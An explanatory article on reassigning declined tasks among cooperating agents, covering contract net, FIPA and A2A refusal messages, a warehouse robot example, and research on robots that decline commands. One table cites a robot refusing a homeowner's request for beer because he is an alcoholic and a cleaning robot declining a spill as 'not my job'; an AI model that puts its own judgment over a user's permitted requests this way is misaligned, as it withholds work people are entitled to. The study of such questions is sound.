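# Reassigning declined tasks among cooperating agents: what a refusal rules out and how its reason can be known

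## How agents hand out tasks, and what counts as a refusal

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that choose their own actions and coordinate by sending one another messages. Many of those messages concern a task that one agent cannot or should not do alone, so it looks for another agent to take the task on. The agent with the task is the manager, and an agent that receives the offer is a worker. These are roles rather than ranks, so a robot that accepts a job can become a manager by splitting it up and offering the pieces to other robots.

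When a worker declines, the manager still has to assign the task, and what it should do next depends on why the worker declined. A robot with a broken gripper and a robot that is busy for ten minutes may send the same message, but only the busy one is worth waiting for.

### Why a cooperating agent declines

An agent may decline a task even when its whole team is working towards the same result, because no member has all the information. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes networks of processors in which no processor has enough information to solve the whole problem and no central store holds all the data. A manager in such a network therefore offers tasks with incomplete information. The worker has its own battery reading, a list of the jobs it has already accepted (some perhaps from other managers) and a view of the floor in front of it. When it declines, it is often because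 of facts that would have stopped the manager from making the offer, had the manager known them.

An agent may pass over a task even when the system is working as designed. Smith's worked example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Managers in that network look for sensors of several types, well spread over their area. Sensor nodes look for the nearest manager, because distance causes communication problems. Each side ranks the possible pairings by its own criteria, so a sensor node may pass over a distant manager's task.

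A worker can decline a task only if the manager doesn't directly control its actions. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, call an agent autonomous when no other agent has direct control over its actions, including its messages. In their online auction example, an auctioneer that controlled the bidders could make any of them bid any amount by calling the right procedure, and the result would have little in common with a real auction. Similarly, a manager that could start the worker's motors itself would have no need to offer it a task. Newer standards also assume that agents are autonomous. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, for example, sets out a common format in which AI agents from different vendors can manage tasks together without access to each other's internal state.

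### The contract net and the plain request

Smith's contract net protocol treats task sharing as a small market. The manager first sends a task announcement to every node, a chosen group or a single node. The announcement gives the conditions a node must meet to bid, a brief description of the task, a list of what a bid should contain, and a deadline. Each node that meets the conditions ranks the announcement against the others it has received. When a node is idle, it may send a bid, which is a short statement of its relevant capabilities. The manager ranks the bids as they arrive and awards the task as soon as one is satisfactory, even if the deadline hasn't passed. The worker, which Smith calls the "contractor", does the task and reports the results, using several interim reports if the manager needs them piece by piece.

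In the traffic network, node 25 announces the job of collecting sensor signals in area A and asks bidders for their positions and sensors. Node 42 bids and lists three sensors, two of type S and one of type T. Node 25 awards it the job and specifies the two type S sensors.

Bids in this cycle are binding, so a worker has little room to decline a task once it has bid. A worker that wins several awards at once queues them. Smith considered letting workers refuse awards, which would have prevented such queues but required at least one extra acknowledgment message per transaction. So in the ordinary cycle a worker declines a task by not bidding, and the manager receives no message from it.

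Smith did provide for an explicit refusal in one case. A manager that has already selected a node can skip the announcement and send that node a directed award. The node must reply whether it accepts or refuses. It refuses if it doesn't meet the conditions or lacks the procedures for that type of task. Otherwise, it applies the designer's criteria for the task.

The directed award is close to the simplest arrangement, a request that the other agent either agrees to or refuses. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for agent communication, specified the usual form of such a request. Under its request protocol (FIPA, 2002), the worker answers with *refuse* or *agree*, and it may leave out the *agree* when the job is quick. A worker that has agreed must later send a *failure*, a notice that the job is done, or a notice that includes the results. The companion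 *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines each type of message and gives examples. In one, an agent asks another to deliver a box to a certain location, and the other agrees but adds that the job has low priority.

FIPA also standardised the contract net, with two changes that matter for refusals. An agent that receives the call for proposals but does not submit a proposal must send a *refuse*. The manager must also send a rejection to each losing bidder. Smith's version did not notify losing bidders, because doing so would probably have added a lot of message traffic.

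### Refusal and the events that resemble it

A refusal is a worker's message that it will not do an offered task. The worker may send this message instead of doing the task or after abandoning the task. FIPA's message format has a place for the reason. In FIPA's example, a booking agent declines to reserve a flight because the customer's account has insufficient funds.

A failure is a report that the worker tried the task and did not complete it. For example, an agent tries to open the file foo.txt and finds that it does not exist. The difference between a failure and a refusal matters to a manager because an attempt can leave things changed. A robot that tries to move a crate and fails may leave it on the floor, instead of on the shelf where it would have stayed if the robot had refused.

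Only idle nodes bid in Smith's network, so a busy node does not reply to an announcement. The manager cannot tell whether a silent node is busy, lacks a suitable sensor or has broken down, unless it requests the special replies that Smith added for this purpose. FIPA uses a deadline for replies, which keeps the manager from waiting forever, but the manager still does not learn why an agent failed to reply.

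A manager cancels a task when it no longer wants it done. For example, an agent that had asked for a notice whenever the price of widgets rose above 50 might withdraw that request. Under FIPA's definition, a *cancel* only informs the worker that the manager has dropped its intention to have the task done. A manager that wants the work stopped has to request that separately, and the worker is free to ignore the request.

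The manager can also reject a bid. For example, a buyer might turn down a seller's offer of 50 boxes of plums because the price is too high. The worker, in this case the seller, was willing, so the rejection is not evidence of what the worker cannot do.

Some replies only postpone the answer. For example, a worker can send FIPA's *not-understood* when it cannot interpret a request. The manager can then infer that its request had no effect, but not whether the worker would have accepted a clearer one.

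Vocabulary differs between standards and can easily mislead. A2A is now at version 1.0, and the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to that version describes a task as a unit of work with a state and a history. Google Cloud's technical reference for the protocol, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, lists the possible states, including *rejected*, which means that the agent has decided not to perform the task. This is a refusal by the worker, whereas FIPA's *reject-proposal* is a message from the manager.

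| Event | FIPA message | A2A task state |
|---|---|---|
| Worker declines at the outset | *refuse* | rejected |
| Worker gives up after agreeing | *refuse* or *failure* | rejected |
| Worker tries and does not complete the task | *failure* | failed |
| Manager withdraws the task | *cancel* | canceled |
| Manager turns down a bid | *reject-proposal* | none |

The meaning of "cancel" also varies. Chopra and Singh favour protocols that track what each agent has committed to do for another. In their terms, the committed agent, here the worker, cancels a commitment, and the agent it was made to can release the worker from it.

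One case in the table, a worker that agrees and later gives up, falls between refusal and failure. Two FIPA documents, both dated 3 December 2002, treat it differently for requests to act once some condition comes true, such as sending a notice as soon as an alarm occurs. Under the FIPA protocol for such requests, a worker that has agreed and can no longer perform the action sends a *failure*. Under the FIPA message library, a worker that decides it can no longer honour the commitment sends a *refuse*. Like the library, Google Cloud's reference treats this as a refusal. An agent may mark a task as rejected at the start, or later, once it has determined that it can't or won't proceed. This convention is more helpful to a manager, which may otherwise record a failure and wrongly conclude that a job is hard when a robot dropped it only because a more urgent one came up.

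### What the manager can do next

Protocols give little guidance on what to do after a refusal. FIPA's request protocol ends with the *refuse*, and in A2A a rejected task is in a terminal state. The manager must decide what to do next, and it has three options.

The manager can offer the same worker a different task. This makes sense when the obstacle concerns only the declined task and the worker is still fit for other work. In Smith's protocol, an idle node can make such a match easier to find by announcing that it is available and listing its criteria for a task. A manager with a suitable task waiting replies with a directed award.

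A manager can make the same offer to the same worker later, which is worth doing if the obstacle will pass with time. Smith's managers can do something similar with whole groups of workers. If the deadline passes without an acceptable bid, a manager may wait and then announce the task again.

Alternatively, the manager can offer the task to another worker. In Smith's simulation program, when a worker refuses a directed award, the manager by default announces the task for bids. Smith describes the same remedy for a worker that breaks down during a job. The default works well if the obstacle is specific to the worker that refused, but the next worker will also run into any obstacle that lies in the task or the place where the work is done. The default applies only where the task's designer has not written a procedure for handling refusals, so Smith left room for better rules.

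### Three robots and a crate

The running example is a small, invented warehouse where a supervisor program directs three robots, R1, R2 and R3. The supervisor has to assign the jobs of lifting a crate in aisle 4 and scanning the shelves in aisle 2. It offers the lifting job to R1, which declines without giving a reason. There are four possible reasons, and we assume that exactly one is true.

| Reason for R1's refusal | Probability, given the refusal | What it rules out |
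|---|---|---|
| Faulty gripper | 0.4 | Lifting and carrying by R1 |
| Busy until 10:20 | 0.3 | Every task for R1 until 10:20 |
| Low battery | 0.2 | Every task for R1 until it has recharged |
| Hazard in aisle 4 | 0.1 | Work in aisle 4 for every robot |

The probabilities are conditional on the refusal. A figure of 0.4 for the gripper means that a faulty gripper causes four in ten of R1's refusals of this crate, not that the gripper is faulty on four mornings in ten.

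The supervisor can combine its moves, for instance by giving the crate to R2 and the scanning to R1. This is ideal if R1's gripper is faulty, because R1 can still scan and R2 can lift. If R1 is busy or low on battery, R2 can still take the crate, but R1 will refuse the scanning too. If there is a hazard in aisle 4, R1 can safely scan aisle 2, but the supervisor has sent R2 towards the hazard.

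## What a refusal message tells the manager

To tell a faulty gripper from a hazard in aisle 4, the supervisor depends first on what R1 can put in its message. The contract net, FIPA's message library and A2A all let the worker give a reason for refusing. They differ in what else the worker has to state and in whether a program can use the reason.

### The justification slot in the contract net

In the contract net, a node that receives a directed award acknowledges it at two levels. The communication software handles the low-level acknowledgment, and a negative one means the message did not arrive correctly. The high-level acknowledgment concerns the task, and Smith words a negative one as "I can't execute this contract because", followed by the reason. Without this separation, a manager could mistake a transmission error for a refusal and look for another worker when it only needed to resend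 the award.

An acceptance contains only the name of the contract. A refusal also has a refusal justification slot, where the node gives its reasons. Smith offers two examples. INELIGIBLE means the node does not meet the conditions in the award. NO TEMPLATE means it lacks the task template, the set of procedures for handling that type of task.

A missing template is easier to fix than missing hardware. Bidders in Smith's network can ask a manager to send a procedure with an award. A manager that receives NO TEMPLATE could likewise send the template and repeat the award, although Smith doesn't describe this step. INELIGIBLE is harder to act on because it doesn't identify which condition the node failed. If the award requires a sensor and a position in area A, the node may lack the sensor or be outside that area.

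Nodes fill the slot in a simple notation of objects, attributes and values that every node can read. Smith's simulation program supplies general terms such as TASK and PROCEDURE, and the designer adds terms for the application, such as SENSOR. A program can therefore read the reason, but only if a designer anticipated it. R1 could not report a hazard in aisle 4 until the designer added a term for hazards.

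The program's default settings also limit which refusals a manager will see. A node that is eligible and has the template accepts a directed award by default, and the contract then waits until the node's processor is free. A busy R1 would therefore accept the crate task and queue it, and the supervisor would never receive a refusal that meant "busy" unless a designer added a rule for busy nodes to refuse.

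Smith defined a term for busy nodes, but it applies to announcements. When an announcement attracts no bids, the manager can ask nodes to reply immediately, and a node may then answer BUSY, INELIGIBLE or LOW RANKING. LOW RANKING means that the node could do the task but prefers other tasks, a case that FIPA's formal definition of a refusal does not cover.

### The formal definition of *refuse*

FIPA defined its messages in logic to give agents from different developers an unambiguous reference for what each message means. Each definition includes feasibility preconditions, which must hold for an agent to send the message sincerely, and a rational effect, which the sender wants to bring about.

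Let *i* be the worker, *j* the manager, *a* the act as performed by the worker, and φ the reason. A *refuse* then consists of two simpler messages, one after the other:

```
disconfirm(j, Feasible(a))
inform(j, φ ∧ ¬Done(a) ∧ ¬Iᵢ Done(a))
```

An agent sends a *disconfirm* when it believes that something is false and that the receiver thinks it true or likely. An *inform* tells the receiver that something is true. If R1 refuses to lift the crate because of its gripper, the parts have these meanings:

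| Part | Meaning | In R1's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| *disconfirm* Feasible(a) | The act is not possible for the worker | R1 cannot lift this crate |
| φ | The reason | R1's gripper is faulty |
| ¬Done(a) | The worker has not done the act | R1 has not lifted the crate |
| ¬Iᵢ Done(a) | The worker has no intention of doing it | R1 does not intend to lift the crate |

R1 must believe all of this to send the message sincerely. It must also believe that the supervisor thinks R1 can lift the crate, or probably can. The supervisor made the offer because it lacked a fact, and a refusal in this sense corrects the mistake by supplying that fact. The rational effect is that the supervisor comes to share R1's beliefs.

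The last two rows of the table matter for reassignment. R1 has not lifted the crate and doesn't intend to, so the supervisor can offer the job to R2 without sending two robots for the same crate. However, ¬Done(a) means only that the act is incomplete. If R1 had agreed to the job and then given up halfway, ¬Done(a) would still hold, even though the crate might already be off the shelf.

The reason φ can be any proposition the worker can express, including the constant *true*. The reason *true* gives the manager no information about why the worker refused, since it holds in all circumstances. If R1 gave this reason, it would send the same message for a faulty gripper, a low battery, a busy period or a hazard. FIPA doesn't guarantee that the manager will understand a more informative reason, although it expects a cooperative agent to try to explain its refusal constructively.

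### One act by one agent

The act in the formula includes the agent that would perform it, so R1's refusal is only about R1 lifting this crate. The supervisor can't deduce from it whether R1 can scan aisle 2 or whether R2 can lift the crate. The formula also has no term for duration, so the supervisor doesn't learn whether R1 will still be unable to lift the crate at 10:20.

To conclude more, a manager has to combine the reason with what it already knows. In FIPA's example of the refused flight, the customer's agent asked for a ticket from London Heathrow to Munich on 27 September 1997. Formally, the refusal covers one booking agent, one route and one date. But a customer's agent that understands payments can infer from the lack of funds that another booking agent would probably refuse to charge the same account, that a cheaper ticket might be possible, and that a deposit might solve the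 problem. If the booking agent had given *true* as its reason, the customer's agent could not have inferred any of this.

### Workers that are able but unwilling

A worker that could do a task but would rather not cannot sincerely send a *refuse*. Suppose R1's gripper works, but R1 prefers to finish a more urgent job. R1 doesn't intend to lift the crate, but it also doesn't believe that lifting is impossible, so it doesn't meet the precondition for denying feasibility. It could truthfully send an *inform* that it doesn't intend to lift the crate, but FIPA's request protocol requires a worker that has understood a request to answer with *refuse* or *agree*.

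FIPA doesn't follow this restriction in its own text. It tells an agent that is asked whether something is true to send a *refuse* if the agent doesn't know, or if it won't permit the asking agent to know. The same message can therefore come from an agent that is unable to answer or from one that is able to but chooses not to.

A designer can reconcile the two passages by treating the worker's own rules as preconditions of the act. FIPA's description gives some support for this, since an agent refuses when it can't meet all the preconditions of an action, "both implicit and explicit". In one of its examples, the action requires more privilege than the requesting agent has, though the worker may have all the equipment it needs. This broader reading fits FIPA's examples better but makes the message less informative, because "not feasible" could then refer to either a broken gripper or a company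 policy.

The manager can't easily find out which reading a worker's designer intended. FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an implementation conforms to its formal model, and left this to further work. The standard also doesn't cover insincere agents, such as those protecting confidential information.

### Failures, and reasons that may not be causes

FIPA's *failure* differs from *refuse* mainly in what the manager learns about feasibility. The worker informs the manager that:

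```
∃e: Single(e) ∧ Done(e, Feasible(a) ∧ Iᵢ Done(a)) ∧ φ ∧ ¬Done(a) ∧ ¬Iᵢ Done(a)
```

Here *e* is the attempt. Just before *e*, the act was feasible and the worker intended to do it. Now the act is not done, the worker no longer intends to do it, and φ is true. So if R1 sends a *failure*, the supervisor may conclude that lifting the crate was feasible when R1 tried, whereas a *refuse* would mean that it was not feasible.

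FIPA's example of a missing file shows that managers shouldn't rely much on this inference, since no agent can open a file that does not exist. FIPA first describes the act as one that the sender considered feasible, then says the manager may believe it was feasible. Only the first description fits the missing file. A manager should therefore take a *failure* as evidence that the worker expected to succeed, but not always as evidence that a second attempt could succeed.

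Neither formula contains a term for "because". Each joins the reason φ to the other statements with "and". FIPA notes this explicitly for *failure* and explains the choice in its entry for *reject-proposal*, the message a manager sends to turn down a bid. Relating cause to effect is hard in general, so the formal model records only that the sender believed the reason at the time. FIPA's prose on *refuse* does describe φ as the causal reason, so a manager that treats φ as the cause is relying on the prose.

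This can mislead a manager even when every statement is true. Suppose R1 has a faulty gripper and a battery at 30 per cent, which is enough for the lift. A *refuse* with the reason "battery at 30 per cent" satisfies the formula, since the battery is at 30 per cent and R1 can't lift the crate. The supervisor sends R1 to recharge and offers the crate again, and R1 refuses again because its gripper is still faulty.

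### The *rejected* state in A2A

Developers today are more likely to encounter A2A. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the project, reported in a press release that more than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026 (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Companies have also begun to adopt the current version. For example, MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* record a move from version 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 in August 2026.

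A2A's *rejected* state covers both agents that can't proceed and agents that won't, so an unwilling worker can reject a task sincerely, which it could not do under FIPA's formal definition. But the manager can't tell from the state alone whether the worker is unable or unwilling.

An A2A worker that needs more information can move the task to *input required*, and one that needs credentials can move it to *authentication required*. Both states only interrupt the task, so work can continue once the manager supplies what is missing. Under FIPA's definition, a worker would refuse in some of these cases, for example when the requester has insufficient privilege. If an A2A worker uses the interrupted states properly, a rejection is some evidence that a password or an answer from the manager would not have been enough.

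A worker doesn't have to give a reason for a rejection. In Google Cloud's reference, a task's status consists of a state, a message and a timestamp, and only the state is mandatory. The worker can put an explanation in the message, as text or structured data. But there is no dedicated field for a reason and no standard list of reasons, so a program can't count on finding a reason it can interpret.

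Google's specification lets developers add what is missing through extensions, which can give metadata a fixed format. An agent lists its extensions in its agent card, a published description of its skills and requirements, and can make any of them compulsory. A warehouse company could define an extension with codes for gripper faults, low batteries, busy periods and hazards. Another vendor's manager would understand the codes only if its developers had implemented the same extension.

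The rules for errors are stricter. Under Google's specification, every error response must include a machine-readable code and a human-readable message. Servers should also use different codes for temporary and permanent system failures, and they may say when to retry. The same details would help a manager after a refusal. If an overloaded agent returns an error with a retry time, the manager knows when to try again, but if the agent creates a task and rejects it without comment, the manager has to guess whether and when to retry.

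Under the specification, a server should not let a client distinguish a task that doesn't exist from one the client isn't allowed to see, because the difference would leak information. A worker may have a similar motive for leaving out the reason for a rejection, so an empty explanation isn't always a sign of careless design.

A worker might also decline without using the *rejected* state. An A2A agent can answer a request with either a task or a plain message, so it could write that it won't lift the crate. A language model would probably recognize this as a refusal, but a program that checks only for rejected tasks would miss it.

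### Making another offer after a rejection

A rejection closes the task, but the manager can still approach the same agent again. If the manager sends another message to the rejected task, it gets an error. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* argues that this rule lets clients refer to a finished task without worrying that it will change, and match each set of inputs to its outputs.

The manager can instead start a new task in the same context, which is Google's term for a group of related tasks and messages. The new request should include a reference to the rejected task, and the agent should use that reference to understand the request. The supervisor could offer R1 the scanning job this way, or offer it the crate again at 10:20, but can't tell from a bare rejection which of these offers R1 would accept.

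A2A also lets a manager list its tasks with an agent, filtered by state, context and date. A supervisor could use this to retrieve every task R1 had rejected since the morning. Even if R1 gave no reasons, the supervisor would have a record of which tasks R1 rejected and in what order.

### When a refusal arrives as a failure

Information can also be lost between the worker and the manager. Corti, a healthcare AI company, offers its agents through two interfaces: JSON-RPC, a format for calling functions on another computer, and REST, a common style of web request. A manager that connects through JSON-RPC can see the *rejected* and *authentication required* states, but one that connects through REST sees both as *failed*, with a descriptive status message.

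Corti's system rejects a task before processing if the customer has insufficient credits or the configuration is invalid. It marks the rejected task *failed*, the same state it uses for errors during processing. A REST client that checks only the state therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and it might try to clean up after work that never took place.

The mistake could be more serious for authentication problems. A Corti task that needs authentication can resume once somebody fixes the login, but *failed* is a terminal state, so a client that acts on it may give up on a task that needed only a password.

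A person or a language model can still read the status message to see what went wrong. An ordinary program would have to search it for familiar phrases, which would stop working if Corti changed the wording. Google's specification aims to keep the core meaning of messages the same across interfaces, but Corti's REST interface does not fully achieve this. A developer who needs to tell refusals from failures should use JSON-RPC. If only REST is available, the client should at least check the status message before sending the agent another task, because a customer who has run out of credits will probably get the same result until somebody tops up the account.

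## What each reason rules out, and for how long

A manager that knows why a worker declined one task can offer it another that the reason doesn't rule out. For example, R1 can still scan shelves with a faulty gripper, but not with a low battery.

### The scope of a reason

The scope of a reason is the set of tasks, agents and times that it rules out. To check an offer against a scope, write the offer as a triple (*t*, *a*, *τ*), where *t* is the task, *a* is the agent that would do it and *τ* is the time of the work. If *S(r)* is the scope of the reason *r*, the offer makes sense only if:

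```
(t, a, τ) ∉ S(r)
```

Each of the manager's three options changes one part of the triple. Offering R1 a different task changes *t*, offering the crate to R2 changes *a*, and asking R1 again later changes *τ*. A change helps only if it takes the offer out of the scope. Asking R1 again at 10:20 won't help unless somebody has repaired its faulty gripper by then.

For the four possible reasons behind R1's refusal, the rule gives these results:

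| Reason | Tasks ruled out | Agents affected | What ends the refusal | Best next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gripper | Lifting and carrying | R1 | A repair | Offer the crate to R2 and the scanning to R1 |
| Busy until 10:20 | All | R1 | The end of its current job | Offer the crate to R2, or to R1 again at 10:20 |
| Low battery | All except recharging | R1 | A recharge | Send R1 to recharge and offer the crate to R2 |
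| Hazard in aisle 4 | All work in aisle 4 | Every robot | Removal of the hazard | Offer R1 the scanning and hold the crate job until the aisle is safe |

The rule removes offers that the known reason would block. The remaining offers may still fail, since R2's battery may also be low. The rule also doesn't rank them. If R2 would need half an hour to reach aisle 4, the supervisor might do better to wait for R1.

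To know which tasks a reason rules out, the manager also has to know what each task requires. A faulty gripper rules out lifting because lifting needs a gripper. If the manager keeps a list of the equipment, charge and location each task needs, it can work out mechanically which tasks are ruled out. Without such a list, it can't tell whether R1 could push the crate along the floor instead.

A new offer can fall outside a refusal's scope and still serve the original purpose. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by rewriting an Isaac Asimov story about a robot called Speedy. An engineer tells Speedy to fetch selenium from Sector 38, and Speedy declines because the geological charts show volcanic activity there. The engineer replies that Sectors 23, 31 and 39 to 44 also have selenium, and Speedy sets off. The reason ruled out a place,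 much like the hazard in aisle 4, so the engineer could keep the goal and change the location.

People seem to make this kind of adjustment readily. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of soda cans. The robot obeyed for most of the towers but protested when told to knock over a red one, which participants had seen it finish building. Nearly all the participants who still had other towers left responded by sending the robot to those. They treated the refusal as applying only to the red tower, though the robot's willingness to knock down the others made this easy to infer.

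### Briggs and Scheutz's five tests

A designer can't list every reason a worker might have for refusing, so it would be useful to predict a refusal's scope from a few general categories. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) proposes five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a person's request. The paper covers when a robot should decline and how it should explain itself, not reassignment, so the last column below is an inference from its questions.

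| Test | What the robot asks | Likely scope if the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do X? | Tasks of this type, until the robot learns |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do X now? Am I normally able to? | Tasks that need the missing ability, perhaps only for now |
| Goal priority and timing | Am I able to do X right now? | Less urgent tasks, until the current one ends |
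| Social role and obligation | Does my social role oblige me to do X? | Requests from this person, or outside the robot's job |
| Normative permissibility | Would X violate a normative principle? | This action, for as long as the principle applies to it |

The knowledge test is a good guide to which tasks a refusal rules out but a poor guide to how long it rules them out. A robot that can learn needs to work out whether it could learn the task, from whom, and whether it could do so soon enough to finish when the person expects. Briggs and Scheutz regard these as hard questions. In Smith's network, a node could obtain a missing procedure in a message, whereas a robot that has to practise a new grip might need days. If learning would take longer than finding another worker, the manager should treat the refusal as permanent for the task at hand.

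The capacity test checks whether a robot can do the task now and whether it normally can, and the answers give some indication of how long a refusal will apply. A robot with a broken gripper can't lift now but normally can. A robot built without a gripper can't lift now and never could, so the manager can remove it from the candidates for lifting jobs. However, a robot with an empty battery gives the same two answers as the robot with the broken gripper. The manager would expect the robot with the empty battery back after a recharge and the one with the broken gripper back after a technician's visit, and it would have different work for them in the meantime.

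A refusal based on priority rules out only tasks that matter less than the current one. The warehouse example simplifies this by assuming that R1 refuses everything until 10:20. A real robot busy scanning shelves might turn down a crate task but still accept an urgent request to clear a blocked fire exit. To predict which tasks the worker would still accept, the manager needs to know what the worker is doing and how important it is.

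When a refusal is based on social role, its scope also depends on who makes the request. Under Briggs and Scheutz's rules, a robot is obliged to do what a supervisor wants unless the goal is reserved for administrators. If R1 refuses to switch off its collision sensor because only an administrator may order that, a later request from the same supervisor will fail too, as will the supervisor's request to R2 if R2 has the same rule. An administrator would have to make the request. In an example from Briggs and colleagues, a care home resident asks a robot to come to her room when its duty is to stay in the common area. A refusal would rule out the errand for this robot during its current assignment, but a robot with different duties could go.

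The rules for permissibility are the most explicit about other agents. With *g* as the goal and *α* as any agent, they include:

```
obl(α, g) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬g) ⇒ goal(α, g)
unsafe(g) ⇒ ∀α: per(α, ¬g)
```

Under the upper rule, an agent adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and not permitted to leave it undone. The lower rule permits every agent to leave an unsafe goal undone. A goal is unsafe if achieving it might harm any agent. So if moving the crate out of aisle 4 is unsafe, R2 and R3 can decline on the same grounds as R1.

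However, "every agent" in the formula can mislead, because the goal may refer to one particular robot. In Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration, the unsafe goal was for a particular robot, standing at the edge of a surface, to move forward one metre. A robot in the middle of the same surface could have moved forward safely.

The demonstration also shows how a refusal can end. A person told the robot to walk forward. The robot began its walking routine, but its sonar found no support ahead, so it declined and gave that reason. The person repeated the command, and the robot declined again, saying that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this and walked forward when the person gave the command again.

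The missing support therefore led to two kinds of refusal, first because the robot's attempt failed and a moment later because the action broke a safety rule. A manager that inferred each refusal's scope from its category might have drawn different conclusions from the two replies, even though the same edge caused both.

The robot stopped refusing although the edge was still there. It had new information, and its safety rule allowed for exceptions, one of which the promise supplied. A manager should therefore consider whether it knows something that would remove the worker's objection. If R1 declines because of a hazard in aisle 4 and the supervisor has just received confirmation that a cleaner removed it, the supervisor can tell R1 and repeat the offer straight away.

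Missing information can also make a refusal last too long. The sonar check was part of the walking routine, which the robot didn't start the second time, so it relied on the fact it had stored a moment earlier. If somebody had pushed a table against the edge between the two requests, the robot might have declined for a reason that no longer held, unless another part of its software had updated the stored fact. Designers can avoid this by having the robot record when it observed each fact and recheck old facts before declining because of them.

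Briggs and Scheutz presented this as a proof of concept. They had written the explanations for particular cases by hand and had not yet tested the system systematically with people. When the robot had no specific reason to report, it apologized and said only that it could not do the task. A manager would not be able to work out from that what the refusal ruled out or for how long.

### Ten refusals and their grounds

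In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) use ten examples to examine machines that deliberately decline a person's command. They argue that such a machine must be able to justify its refusal, and they sort the justifications into three grounds. The ground is objective when evidence shows the refusal is necessary, normative when the machine is following a legal or ethical norm, and practical when declining is more efficient.

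| Example | Request | Why the robot declines | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to cross | A driver is running a red light | Objective |
| Priority | A patient asks a nurse robot for water | Another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest | Objective |
| Unavailability | A homeowner asks for a sandwich | The robot's battery is empty | Objective |
| Inability | A homeowner asks for a sandwich | There is no food in the house | Objective |
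| Emergency | A passenger bound for hospital orders an illegal U-turn | The turn is illegal, but the passenger forces it | Normative |
| Robot safety | A passenger asks a taxi to drive off-road | The trip would damage the taxi | Normative |
| Lawfulness | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn on an empty street | The turn is illegal even if nobody sees it | Normative |
| Conscientious objection | Somebody asks for phishing emails | Sending them is immoral | Normative |
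| Clash of autonomy | A homeowner asks for a beer | The homeowner is an alcoholic | Normative |
| Not my job | Somebody asks a cleaning robot to clean up a spill | Another robot is due to clean that floor | Practical |

Little can be inferred from these grounds about how long a refusal lasts or which agents it rules out. All four objective refusals rest on evidence, but the guide dog's lasts for a few seconds, until the car has passed. The nurse robot's lasts until somebody has treated the other patient, and meanwhile any free robot could bring the water.

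The two sandwich examples differ even more. A robot with an empty battery can't do anything, but a second robot in the same house could make the sandwich. If the fridge is empty, no robot in the house can make one, though the robot that declined could still vacuum the floor. If the manager mistakes the lack of food for a problem with the robot, it will send a second robot to the same empty fridge.

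Briggs and Scheutz's capacity test doesn't separate these cases either, because both robots can normally make a sandwich and neither can now. Slavkovik and colleagues' terms, "unavailability" and "inability", distinguish them only if every designer uses the terms the same way. A designer might well choose "inability" for a robot with an empty battery, since it is unable to make a sandwich. The same term could describe a robot with a missing arm, which needs a new part rather than a charger.

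The manager needs the fact behind the refusal, and Slavkovik and colleagues would require the machine to supply it. When a machine refuses a task as infeasible, they ask for an account, a record of what it attempted and what it observed as a result. If the record shows that the robot opened the fridge and the cupboards and found nothing, the manager can infer that a second robot would find nothing either. If it shows that the robot never left its charging bay, the manager can send another.

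A safety refusal needs a safety analysis to support it, and a refusal based on efficiency needs details of the machine's competing responsibilities. For a normative refusal, the machine should identify the norm and the reason it exists, which would also help establish the refusal's scope. For example, two rules might both keep the machine out of aisle 4 today, one because of stocktaking and the other because the shelving is weak, but only the stocktaking rule lapses when the stocktaking ends.

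The cleaning robot's refusal is unusual because the manager's best response may be to do nothing. Slavkovik and colleagues allow a machine to decline a task when it believes that another agent is capable, bears more responsibility for the task and will get to it within a reasonable time. If the belief is correct, offering the spill to another robot will send two robots to the same floor, but if it is wrong and the manager does nothing, the spill will remain. The manager should check the schedule before deciding whether to reassign the task.

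Slavkovik and colleagues also describe machines that always decline commands from a predefined set. The designer might define the set by context, type of task or user, for instance all requests that involve private information or come from a certain person. A manager could easily use such a list because each entry already defines which requests are ruled out. The approach is less robust, however, because the machine will keep declining in circumstances the designer didn't foresee.

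### When a manager may override a refusal

The scope rule assumes that the manager will respect the refusal and look for an offer outside its scope. An override is different, because the manager repeats the offer within the scope and instructs the worker to go ahead anyway. Slavkovik and colleagues set out when a human user should be able to do this:

| Reason for the refusal | Can the user override it? |
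|---|---|
| Not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including people nearby | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

No instruction will make a faulty gripper work, so the supervisor can't override that refusal. If R1 is busy with routine scanning, an emergency could justify ordering it to stop and lift the crate. A hazard in aisle 4 could fall into either of two rows. If it is a pool of oil that might damage R1's wheels, the supervisor may override the refusal in an emergency. But if it is an unstable shelf next to a person, the supervisor may never override the refusal, because the person at risk can't consent to the danger as the operator can.

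The user must show authority to give the instruction and accept liability for the result. For normative refusals, Slavkovik and colleagues also want a structured dialogue in which the user contests the machine's reasons. A supervisor program could prove its authority with a credential, but it can't be liable for a broken robot or an injured person. A company that lets a program override refusals would have to decide in advance who accepts liability.

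The paper is inconsistent about whether users can override refusals that protect them. In discussing its examples, it says the user should have no power to insist when complying would seriously harm the user or somebody else, and it includes the guide dog among these cases. But according to its override table and its section on safety, users can insist when they are the ones at risk. The safety section gives the example of a surgeon who judges a risky approach necessary.

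The two positions are compatible if whether a user may override a refusal depends on how much the user knows. The surgeon understands the risk and accepts it, but the guide dog's owner can't see the approaching car, so the command to cross isn't a decision to accept that danger. On this reading, the dog should report the car and allow an override only if the owner has understood the warning. Slavkovik and colleagues do not state such a condition for safety refusals.

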